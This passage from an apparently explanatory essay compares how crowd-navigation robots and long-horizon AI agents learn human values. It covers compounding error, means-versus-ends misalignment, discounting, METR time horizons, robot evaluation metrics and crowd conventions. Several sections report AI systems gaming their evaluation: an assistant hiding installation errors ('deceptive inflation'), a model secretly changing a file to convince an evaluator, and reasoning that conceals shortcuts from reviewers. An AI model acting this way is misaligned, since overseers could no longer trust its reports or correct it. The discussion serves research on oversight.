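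This is because the proof counts whole demonstrations instead of steps. A candidate policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in one run out of ten will almost certainly disagree with at least one of the first hundred demonstrations, however long they are. If a candidate matches all n demonstrations, the chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in a new run is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n. For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that is about 1.4%. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the learned policies worse. The result for text generation was similar but less clear.

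These guarantees require the candidate policies to include the expert's own. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, which people don't always do. For experts who vary, growth with H² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Longer tasks also take more time to demonstrate. A thousand ten-second crossings take less than three hours to record, but a thousand examples of a week-long task take about twenty years of one person's work.

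Compounding error is a weaker reason to doubt learning over long horizons than it seemed in 2010. A harder problem arises even when the machine makes no errors.

### When a means looks like an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that only orders tonight's dinner can order vegetables either way, but one that looks after her meals for years should cook more vegetables if she prefers their taste and look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

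Pedestrians may keep right only to avoid awkward meetings, while Vulcan's social cost applied to positions on the floor itself. Over a few seconds in a corridor, both usually produce the same behavior, keeping right.

Marklund and colleagues show how much the two can differ using a world with three states. The agent's reward is 0 in the ordinary state, -1 per step on the stepping stone, and a large number, M, at the goal. The agent can stay or move. From the ordinary state, an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the stepping stone, moving always leads to the goal, and from there the agent returns to the ordinary state.

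Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends most of its time waiting, and its average reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97.

No policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the stepping stone and stay there, for an average of −1.

Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it scores the stepping stone at +5 instead of −1. The error is understandable, because the stepping stone is one step from the goal. Staying there now earns 5 points per step, while always moving earns ε(5 + 100) / (1 + 2ε), or about 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay on the stepping stone forever, which gives it the worst possible average true reward. Any score above 0.99 for the stepping stone has the same effect with these numbers, so an error of 2 points is enough, even though the goal is worth 100.

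The length of the run decides whether anyone would notice. Start the agent on the stepping stone and let it choose between two habits, always staying and always moving. By the learned reward, moving is better in runs of 2 to 25 steps, because the 100 points outweigh everything it could collect by staying. From 26 steps on, staying is better. Short trials would show an agent that heads straight for the goal. (If it could mix the two habits and knew when the run would end, it could score even higher by stalling and collecting the goal at the last moment.)

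Marklund and colleagues prove a general version. They define a state's value as the reward a person can expect to follow from it, relative to the long-run average, and consider learned rewards that mix true reward with value. For any share of value in the mix, however small, the agent ends up parked if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Reward and value can get mixed because of how people answer questions. As with Knox and colleagues' two cars, people may judge a clip partly by what is about to happen after it, which the usual method of learning from preferences ignores. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, this learned reward leaves the agent parked whenever M is above about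 1.01. Longer clips give some mixture of reward and value.

The theorem about parking covers only this small world, and the paper describes its definition of mixing as probably too strict for real settings. However, something very similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent with a reward function learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because it could keep collecting reward on the ladder but could finish the level only once.

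Robots in crowds face a mild form of this, since designers commonly reward them for getting closer to their destination, which is only a means of reaching it. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for approaching its goal learned to ride in circles around it. The standard remedy is to add a penalty for moving away that equals the reward for moving closer, so that circling brings no net reward. Designers can do this because they know where the destination is. Someone learning Alice's values from her choices doesn't know in advance which of those choices are about means.

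### Changing one's mind as the moment approaches

Over long horizons, it also matters how people weigh the future. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ as much as one now, for some fixed γ. This is the only kind of discounting that never makes today's best plan look worse tomorrow merely because time has passed. Much research in psychology and economics suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, with weights like 1/(1 + kt), which fall quickly at first and then level off.

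*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are successive steps with rewards of −1, −16 and +30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from home, which is better than doing nothing. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who doesn't foresee this change will buy a membership and never use it, someone who foresees it won't buy one, and someone who sticks to the original plan will join and exercise.

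Skalse and Abate prove that even if a machine knows exactly how this person discounts and has unlimited records of what they do, many reward functions still fit the behaviour. In nearly every environment where episodes end, some of these functions imply different best policies if the machine plans with a rule that discounts the very next step differently than the person does. A machine that only predicts or copies the person can ignore this ambiguity, but one meant to look after their health for years can hardly adopt the discount rule that led them to pay for a gym they didn't use.

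The result also covers two exponential rules with different rates, so any mismatch in how the person and the machine weigh time can cause the problem. It shows that misleading reward functions exist, but a learner with other information might rule them out, as Chan and colleagues' learner could when it had only four candidates.

How people discount future rewards matters little over five seconds, so engineers who model pedestrians can use almost any discount rule. Under the hyperbolic rule, even someone who values a reward half as much when it is a day away would give a reward five seconds away 99.99% of its full weight.

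### From five seconds to a working week

Advanced AI systems already work on far longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert would take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and models usually work several times faster than the expert.

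METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is nearly 29,000 times as long as a crowd robot's five-second horizon.

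The exact horizon lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

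Horizons are also shorter at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success but only about an hour and a half at 80%. Everyday work also seems harder than test tasks. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally. The ratio is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

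Compounding errors have clearly not confined AI to short tasks. But if a model finishes a week-long task with a clear specification, that is evidence of skill, and not much evidence about whether the model could work out what the task was for.

### Are long tasks just short ones in a row?

A week's work may be only a series of short tasks, in which case a machine that gets each one right doesn't need to understand anything longer. With 100 tasks and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the whole series succeeds only 37% of the time. Checks can correct errors along the way, as replanning does for a robot. If a check catches nine in ten failures and the machine successfully redoes those tasks, the success rate rises to about 90%.

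METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

The failures don't look like those of a simple chain of steps either. If models failed at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Metavert finds it four to ten times shorter. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Some tasks evidently contain a step that a given model can't do, and dividing the rest of the task into smaller pieces won't help with that step.

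Such links may be impossible to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which experiment is worth running is often a short task, but it requires understanding the whole project.

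Checking every link also brings back the confusion of means with ends, because each check rewards a means. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then for longer and longer, until the compulsion fades. A machine that has learned to value successful exercises can repeat the one-minute exercise for ever, so that every session passes its check but the patient never gets better. A cure would even leave the machine with no more sessions to score well on. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the next means mistaken for an end might be harder to spot.

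The objection holds for projects where people can write the plan and judge the finished product, such as software with a precise specification. Narrow value learning may be enough for these projects, even if they take months, because the people who wrote the plan have already worked out how the steps serve the goal. When people hand over the planning as well, the machine has to choose the steps itself, and to do that it needs to know what they are meant to achieve.

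## Whether anyone can tell how well it went

People who give a machine a task still have to judge how well it went, and a machine that learns from people's judgements can't learn more than those judgements contain. Judging looks easy in a corridor, because anyone nearby can see whether a robot hits someone. Johnson and Kuipers compared Vulcan's two planners only on things that sensors can record.

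Those records don't show what the pedestrians thought of the wheelchair. It passed them at about half a metre with either planner, but at that distance, one that keeps to its own side may feel quite different from one that comes straight down the middle.

### What sensors can record

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) lists eight principles for a robot that moves among people. The paper grew out of a 2022 symposium where researchers defined social navigation in a range of ways.

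| Principle | What it asks of the robot | What instruments can record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Don't harm people, other robots or the surroundings | Collisions, damage, predicted time to collision |
| Comfort | Don't annoy or stress people | Stand-ins, such as distance kept or needless turns |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going | Stand-ins, such as when it enters someone's field of view |
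| Politeness | Be respectful and considerate | Little, so people usually have to judge |
| Social competency | Follow the local norms | Compliance with a norm that someone has already specified |
| Understanding others | Predict and accommodate what people are doing | Near-collisions that better prediction might have prevented |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or resolve a deadlock | Behaviour in encounters staged to cause one |
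| Context | Behave properly for the place and the task | Nothing directly, because context decides how much the others count |

Francis and colleagues explicitly say how to measure only a few of their principles. Physical safety can be measured by collisions and damage, politeness often needs a human judge, and comfort is defined by how people react. In the weighted sum that engineers use as a reward, the first seven principles would be the terms and context would set the weights. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the post.

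Even collision counts can be misleading. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around their developers but then ran into visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way.

A robot that never gives way can score as well as one that does, because people are good at getting out of its way. In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) simulated a robot and a person who start 20 metres apart and head for each other's starting point. The average clearance was 1.18 metres whether the robot drove straight on and the person stepped aside, or the robot did all the avoiding. None of the ten standard metrics clearly showed who had given way. The measures of smoothness slightly favoured the robot that drove straight on, because it never had to turn or brake.

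Wenzel and Probst's remedy is another calculation. At each moment they predict how close the robot and the person will come if neither changes speed or direction, then credit each with the share of the conflict that its own changes removed. The rude robot scores 0 and the person 1, and if both give way equally they get 0.5 each. These scores come from the recorded paths, so nobody had to ask the person anything.

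### Do the numbers agree with the people?

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) checked how well common metrics match people's opinions. They recorded 24 runs of a small wheeled robot in a laboratory, three in each of eight situations, such as passing in a corridor or dealing with a curious person who keeps blocking the way. For each run they computed 11 metrics, including travel time, path length, distance to the closest person and the share of time spent in people's intimate space. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions.

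The researchers sorted the runs into two groups by their metrics, and again by their ratings. They compared the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. With all 11 metrics, the index was −0.04, no better than chance. They then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the metrics. The best subset scored 0.54 and combined average speed, distance to the closest person, time in intimate space, time in personal space, and an estimate of how strongly the robot and people disturb each other's movement.

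For two groups of roughly equal size, 0.54 means that about three of the 24 runs are in the wrong group. That would be decent agreement, but the researchers chose this subset because it scored best on those same 24 runs. If someone sorted the runs by coin toss, the chance of getting no more than three wrong, whichever group is called which, would be about 1 in 3,600. Over 2,047 independent attempts, the chance that at least one does this well is about 43%. The real subsets overlap heavily, so they amount to fewer independent attempts, and the chance of getting this result by luck is lower than 43%. Still, the 0.54 needs to be tested on new runs before anyone relies on it.

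The results were clearer for the individual metrics. Measures of closeness correlated with how unobtrusive and friendly people found the robot. Smoothness was harder to measure, and total turning, the obvious measure, didn't correlate well enough to count. The raters distinguished between the three runs in all eight situations, so they weren't answering at random. But they were watching flat animations, so none of them experienced a robot coming up behind them.

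In a later experiment, reported in *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran eight navigation programs through eight situations five times each, for a total of 320 runs. Ten cameras tracked the robot and the people with millimetre accuracy, giving success rates, times, paths and distances. The 30 participants walked around the robot in the same room and then rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight.

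The robot hit a person in only 7 of the 320 runs, so collisions alone would hardly have separated the programs. Distance was a more useful measure in two of the simpler situations, where participants felt safer with programs that stayed further away. In a harder one, the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as someone came out of it. One very cautious program kept the largest average distance from people, 0.83 metres, but tended to stop in the middle of the turn and reached its goal in only one run out of five. Participants gave it the lowest overall rating of the eight, 2.38 out of 5, and the lowest possible score for naturalness. Their favourite, rated 3.85, kept an average distance of only 0.50 metres and failed in two runs out of five.

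Each combination was run only five times, so most of these rankings are only tendencies. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one difference in the ratings remained significant. The cautious program was rated less natural than two others in the narrow turn.

### Learning the measure from ratings

If no formula captures what people think, engineers can train a network to predict it. Developers of language models call such a network a reward model, and they train the language model to get high scores from it.

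In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) showed people overhead videos of mostly simulated robots, each with a description of the robot's task, and asked for a score between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". They then trained a network on these ratings. On paths held back from training, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, compared with about 0.42 for the best hand-written metrics. Its scores also depended on the robot's task. If the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest runs scored close to zero, but if it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, the fastest runs lost marks.

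The 0.80 depends partly on whose ratings the researchers kept. They kept 22 of 49 raters, after removing people who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or strayed too far from the average opinion. The last rule removes careless raters, but it could also remove careful ones with different customs.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that engineers could train robots to maximise the learned score, which would make it a reward model in the full sense. Such a robot might find paths that the network scores too highly. The network was also trained only on what its raters could see, and an overhead video doesn't show that a robot's motor is loud enough to startle people.

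### When looking good is enough

People who judge an AI agent often see much less than that. The agent may have read web pages that its user never opens, or run hundreds of commands whose output nobody checks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this limited view affects training.

Let G(s) be the true worth of a whole course of events s. Under the usual model of feedback, someone who sees two courses of events prefers s to s′ with probability

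P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β says how reliably the person picks the better one. Now suppose the person sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has to guess what happened. They will compare

G_obs(s) = average of G over everything that O(s) might mean,

weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. A developer who feeds their answers into the usual method will train the system to maximise G_obs instead of G.

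In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installing software can suppress error messages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and that an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried.

| What happened | True worth | What the log shows | Worth in the evaluator's eyes |
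|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −0.5 |
| Assistant never tried | 0 | Nothing | −0.5 |

An assistant that shows its errors is worth 1 on average and appears to be worth 1. One that hides them is worth only 0.5 but appears to be worth 2.75, so training favours hiding. Training would favour showing errors only if the evaluator, on seeing an empty log, thought it more than 80% likely that the assistant had hidden a failure.

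Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, the trained one looks better and evaluators overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which a system reduces how much evaluators underestimate it but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, so that the supervisor is very well informed but there is no time to plan the next step.

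They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, at least one of these faults must appear whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best one doesn't look best. The amount by which any policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference must be larger for the trained policy than for the truly best one, because the trained policy looks better but is worse. The trained policy must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

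Developers could try to model what evaluators believe and correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four small cases. The usual method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from the feedback how much people value each outcome separately. This is a new case of the identifiability problem, because some reward functions fit all the feedback and still favour hiding errors.

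Seeing everything isn't always enough either. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that someone can see a whole mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. They also cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball. The task was short and physical, with a visible result, much like those in crowd navigation, but a bad viewing angle was enough to make the feedback unreliable.

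### Judging research without a score

A reader can see the whole text of a research proposal, but its worth depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement reached 68% on judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence.

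The finished test consists of 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% of the time at low effort. With only 92 pairs, 60% is only narrowly above chance. Every other model scored within the range that guessing would produce.

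All these percentages measure agreement with researchers. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful results, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the researchers even when it was right. Anthropic acknowledges in its post about the test that it is unclear what the correct answers should be, because people disagree.

The researchers also worked quickly. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which fits the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time would presumably have helped with the 17% of disagreements that arose because someone had misread a proposal. Experiments could eventually settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but not the 21% that came from weighing importance,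 tractability and novelty differently.

Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research concentrate on fields where results are easy to score, such as mathematics and software engineering. With a score, an agent can try an idea, check whether the number improves and move on to the next, much as an engineer can tune a robot to keep its distance from people.

Before an agent could work this way on making models less deceptive, someone would have to decide what counts as deception, how to score it and which failures to score. Those decisions are closer to the judgements that models make badly in *TASTE* and that researchers often disagree about.

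### A difference in kind or in degree?

Some outcomes are hard to check in crowds and some are easy to check in advanced AI, so the two differ less here than the contrast between visible and hidden outcomes suggests. Sensors in a corridor don't measure friendliness, and evaluators misjudged even a robot hand's performance. Some AI work is easier to check than a robot's manners. Programmers can run tests on software, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. New instruments can also make hidden things visible, as Wenzel and Probst did for the question of who gave way.

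Crowd navigation and long AI projects also differ in how often people can be wrong about what they are judging. Comfort consists of how people react, so a pedestrian who reports feeling at ease has little to be wrong about. Evaluators can be wrong about whether an installation worked, and asking a hundred more of them won't help if they all see the same empty log. People can also be wrong about some facts in a corridor, such as whether the robot touched someone, but a camera usually records these. Long AI projects probably involve many more facts that neither people nor instruments catch, though so far this is a difference in degree.

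The difference between crowd navigation and advanced AI comes closer to a difference in kind when the system being judged also produces the evidence. Vulcan couldn't alter the record of where it had driven, but an AI agent may write the logs, summary and explanation that people use to judge it. Training can then make those look better without improving the work.

Lang and Forré mention a 2024 experiment in which a language model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, and so convinced the evaluator that a checklist was complete. A model's written reasoning could mislead people in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalised every shortcut that the reasoning mentioned, a model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and anyone who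 counted only the mentions couldn't tell which it had done. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the reasoning would be part of the observation, which the model could change without changing its behaviour.

More raters or longer questionnaires, the usual remedies in social navigation, wouldn't help here. Evidence from outside the system's control might help, even if it doesn't cover everything. In the installation example, suppose evaluators sometimes inspect the computer itself. If they score each hidden failure they find at its true value of −5, they have to find about 78% of them before hiding failures stops benefiting the assistant. If they score each one at −40, finding 9% is enough, provided the assistant can't tamper with what they inspect.

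## Conventions that suit everyone and values that people dispute

People may disagree about whether a machine acted rightly even when they can all see exactly what it did. Pedestrians rarely disagree about which side to walk on. Johnson and Kuipers's wheelchair learned to keep right by counting where people walked, and the count was a good guide to proper behaviour because of the kind of problem that keeping right solves.

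### Why the majority can't be wrong about the right-hand side

Two people, A and B, walk towards each other down a corridor. Each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass easily and each gets one point. Otherwise, they block each other and get nothing. In each cell, A's points come first.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
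| A keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. "Everybody keeps right" and "everybody keeps left" are both equilibria, which means nobody can gain by switching sides alone. People like both equally.

Suppose a share p of the people in a building keep right. A newcomer who keeps right passes smoothly with probability p, and one who keeps left with probability 1 − p, so the newcomer should keep right whenever more than half of the others do. The newcomer can therefore work out what to do by counting what others do, and a small sample can be enough. If 70% of people keep right, there is about a 98% chance that most people in a random sample of 25 will be keeping right.

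Other pedestrians benefit as well. When 70% of people keep right, two who meet at random pass smoothly 58% of the time, and when 90% do, they pass smoothly 82% of the time. The majority also can't be mistaken about the correct side, because the correct side is whichever one most other people use.

Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues measured this preference in a hospital corridor in Bordeaux for *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009). Their 40 volunteers had a slight tendency to pass on the right when they walked around someone standing still. The tendency was significantly stronger when both people were walking, apparently because each adjusted to the other. Each pair met about 20 times in a row, though, so some may just have settled into a habit.

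The researchers also filmed 2,670 pedestrians on a Bordeaux street. When enough people were walking in both directions, they separated into two lanes, but when the street was quiet they spread out almost evenly. A robot that counted people only at quiet times could miss the convention.

Moussaïd and colleagues think that a convention of walking on one side reinforces itself, because even a slight majority gives everyone else a reason to join it. Either side would do, so different regions can settle on different sides. They also deny that pedestrians simply copy the traffic, since people in some parts of Britain walk on the right even though cars there keep left.

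A crowd can form a convention even when its members have opposite preferences. In *Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics*, Morton and Hendy (2018) simulated 60 people in a narrow corridor, half going each way, each with a personal preference for left or right. In one run, walkers gave other people's choices twice as much weight as their own preference, and the crowd settled on the left within ten seconds. When walkers gave little weight to each other's choices, no convention formed. At intermediate weights, the crowd sometimes settled on one side and later switched to the other. A robot could learn such a crowd's convention by watching it, even if half the people there would have preferred the other side.

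### When somebody has to give way

People also have to coordinate at a narrow doorway, but their preferences conflict because each would like to go first. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this a bargaining problem. It has several equilibria that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, and people disagree about which is best.

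Suppose a cart carrying airport passengers meets a pedestrian at a narrow passage. If both go or both wait, neither gets through and both score zero. The other scores are made up.

| | Passengers | Pedestrian | Total | Worse-off side | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart goes first | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Pedestrian goes first | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| They toss a coin (average) | 7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 24.5 |

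Someone who wants the highest total score will let the cart go first, and someone who cares most about the worse-off side will let the pedestrian go first. Someone who multiplies the two scores, a standard compromise between these aims, will toss a coin. All three principles are impartial and have serious defenders. We can't choose between them by counting who usually goes first. If the cart goes first nine times out of ten, pedestrians may think this is fair, or they may be afraid of the cart.

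The most common behaviour can be one that no impartial principle supports. Stastny and colleagues compare two equilibria, one that gives the two sides 15 and 10 points and another that gives them 1 and 11. The second has a much lower total and leaves one side with almost nothing. But if a community is stuck in the second equilibrium, any member who deviates alone does worse, and an observer would see nearly everyone complying.

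Machines can have the same problem with each other. Two companies might each train a negotiating system to be fair, one by maximising the total benefit and the other by protecting the worse-off side, and the two systems could fail to reach a deal. In experiments, Stastny and colleagues found that agents cooperated more when they could switch between several acceptable principles. This flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit, because a stubborn opponent can hold out for the principle that suits it best.

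*What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of why people make way. The researchers showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in a mall or an airport. About half imagined themselves as pedestrians and the rest as passengers. In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, with other people on the left and traffic pylons on the right.

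Most of the pedestrian group said they would move out of the cart's path. Seven said having the cart behind them made them anxious or uncomfortable, and six mentioned the risk of getting hit. Another seven wanted to let a faster vehicle overtake, but only two thought the cart had the right of way. Most of the passenger group expected the cart to stay behind the pedestrian, and 11 of their reasons were that it shouldn't rely on people getting out of the way.

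A camera in that corridor would record one pedestrian after another stepping aside. A robot that learned from the recordings as Vulcan did would treat stepping aside as the norm, because it couldn't tell whether people did so out of courtesy or fear.

The two groups answered slightly different questions here, since pedestrians said what they would do and passengers said what they expected to happen. The comparison is more direct for a sketch in which the cart came up behind a crowd. Pedestrians rated the cart as less safe than passengers did, both when it followed the crowd and when it asked for a way through. These were all responses to sketches, and people might react differently to a real cart.

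Shared rules didn't always produce agreement either. When Golchoubian and colleagues asked where the cart should drive in a corridor where everyone was walking the same way, 37 answers cited the rule that faster vehicles go on the left, and seven cited the rule that vehicles keep right.

A robot that copies a crowd can also copy behaviour that people would condemn if someone pointed it out. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that robots trained to mimic pedestrians may reproduce discrimination. For example, if people in a building step aside less often for members of one ethnic group, a robot will learn this as part of the local manners, and a more accurate learner will copy it more faithfully. Their evidence comes from other uses of machine learning, such as face recognition, and not from observed cases of robots discriminating. They propose that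 a robot should keep checking its own decisions for systematic bias and correct them. This check requires a definition of bias, and they acknowledge that robot navigation has no standard definition of fairness.

Conventions need little enforcement, since someone who breaks one alone hinders only themselves. Where interests conflict, breaking a norm can benefit the person who breaks it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of AI marketing agents that may post misleading content because they compete for engagement on social media. Human societies restrain such behaviour by enforcing norms, and Ye and Steinhardt want to do the same for AI agents. Without enforcement, misleading posts might become the most common kind, and a new agent that learned by copying the most common kind of post would learn to mislead.

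### How far a pavement convention travels

Even keeping right is a convention only in some places, and following it elsewhere can be worse than having no convention. In *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa*, Siebinga (2024) simulated the awkward dance in which two people both step to the same side, then both step back. Each simulated walker had expectations about where the other would pass. Siebinga ran 100 meetings for each combination of expectations and counted a dance whenever both walkers changed sides at least twice.

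| What the two walkers expect | Dances | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side in particular | 6 | 2 |
| The same convention | 3 | 0 |
| Opposite conventions | 26 | 25 |

The collision rate is unrealistic because these walkers couldn't speak or wave each other through. Siebinga also had no recordings of real dances to check the model against. But the large gap between the first and last rows suggests that a robot that learned to keep right in Michigan might do worse in Tokyo than one that had learned nothing.

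*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) compared real pedestrians in the United States and Israel. Local research assistants walked straight at people on a university campus and stepped left or right when they were about a metre away. The researchers recorded a conflict if the two bumped into each other, brushed past or had to swerve abruptly.

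In the United States, 46% of encounters ended in conflict when the assistant stepped left and 31% when they stepped right. In Israel, the figures were 85% and 80%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping right is the default in the United States but not in Israel. With only 245 encounters, the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The gap between left and right was 15 percentage points in the United States and 5 in Israel, but the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 22 points, so Israelis may keep right just as much as Americans do.

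About 38% of the Israeli encounters ended in a bump, against 2% of the American ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that people in Israel mind physical contact less. But the American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on an enclosed stretch of pavement, so some of the difference may come from the setting.

The navigation dataset *ACME* allows a wider comparison, with eight sites in the United States, Germany, Spain, Japan and Singapore. Every site except the one in Spain had overhead cameras to track pedestrians. People in the United States and Germany strongly tended to pass on the right. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left, but less clearly, especially in narrow corridors. The Japanese and Singaporean sites were also the crowded ones, and people in dense crowds often follow each other in lanes instead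 of meeting head-on. The weaker preference there may therefore have more to do with crowding than with culture.

*ACME* suggests that people tend to walk on the side they drive on, but Moussaïd and colleagues doubt this. Evidence from these four countries can't settle the question, because people in each country walk and drive on the same side. Japan offers a better test. Morton and Hendy cite reports that pedestrians in Osaka and Tokyo favour opposite sides, although cars keep left in both cities.

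*ACME* also tests how well patterns learned from one set of pedestrians carry over to another. It compares five programs that predict where people will walk, all trained on ETH and UCY, two small older collections of mostly outdoor recordings. Each program saw 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds, and only the best guess was scored. The newest program's average error was 0.21 metres on the older recordings and 0.31 metres on *ACME*, rising to 0.54 metres for *ACME* pedestrians who were moving.

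Differences in culture, crowding and setting could all contribute to this drop in accuracy. *ACME* includes a science museum, indoor corridors and many people standing around, while most people in the older recordings are walking. The published errors combine all the countries, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from culture. Seven of the eight sites were university campuses, where people may differ less between countries than they do elsewhere.

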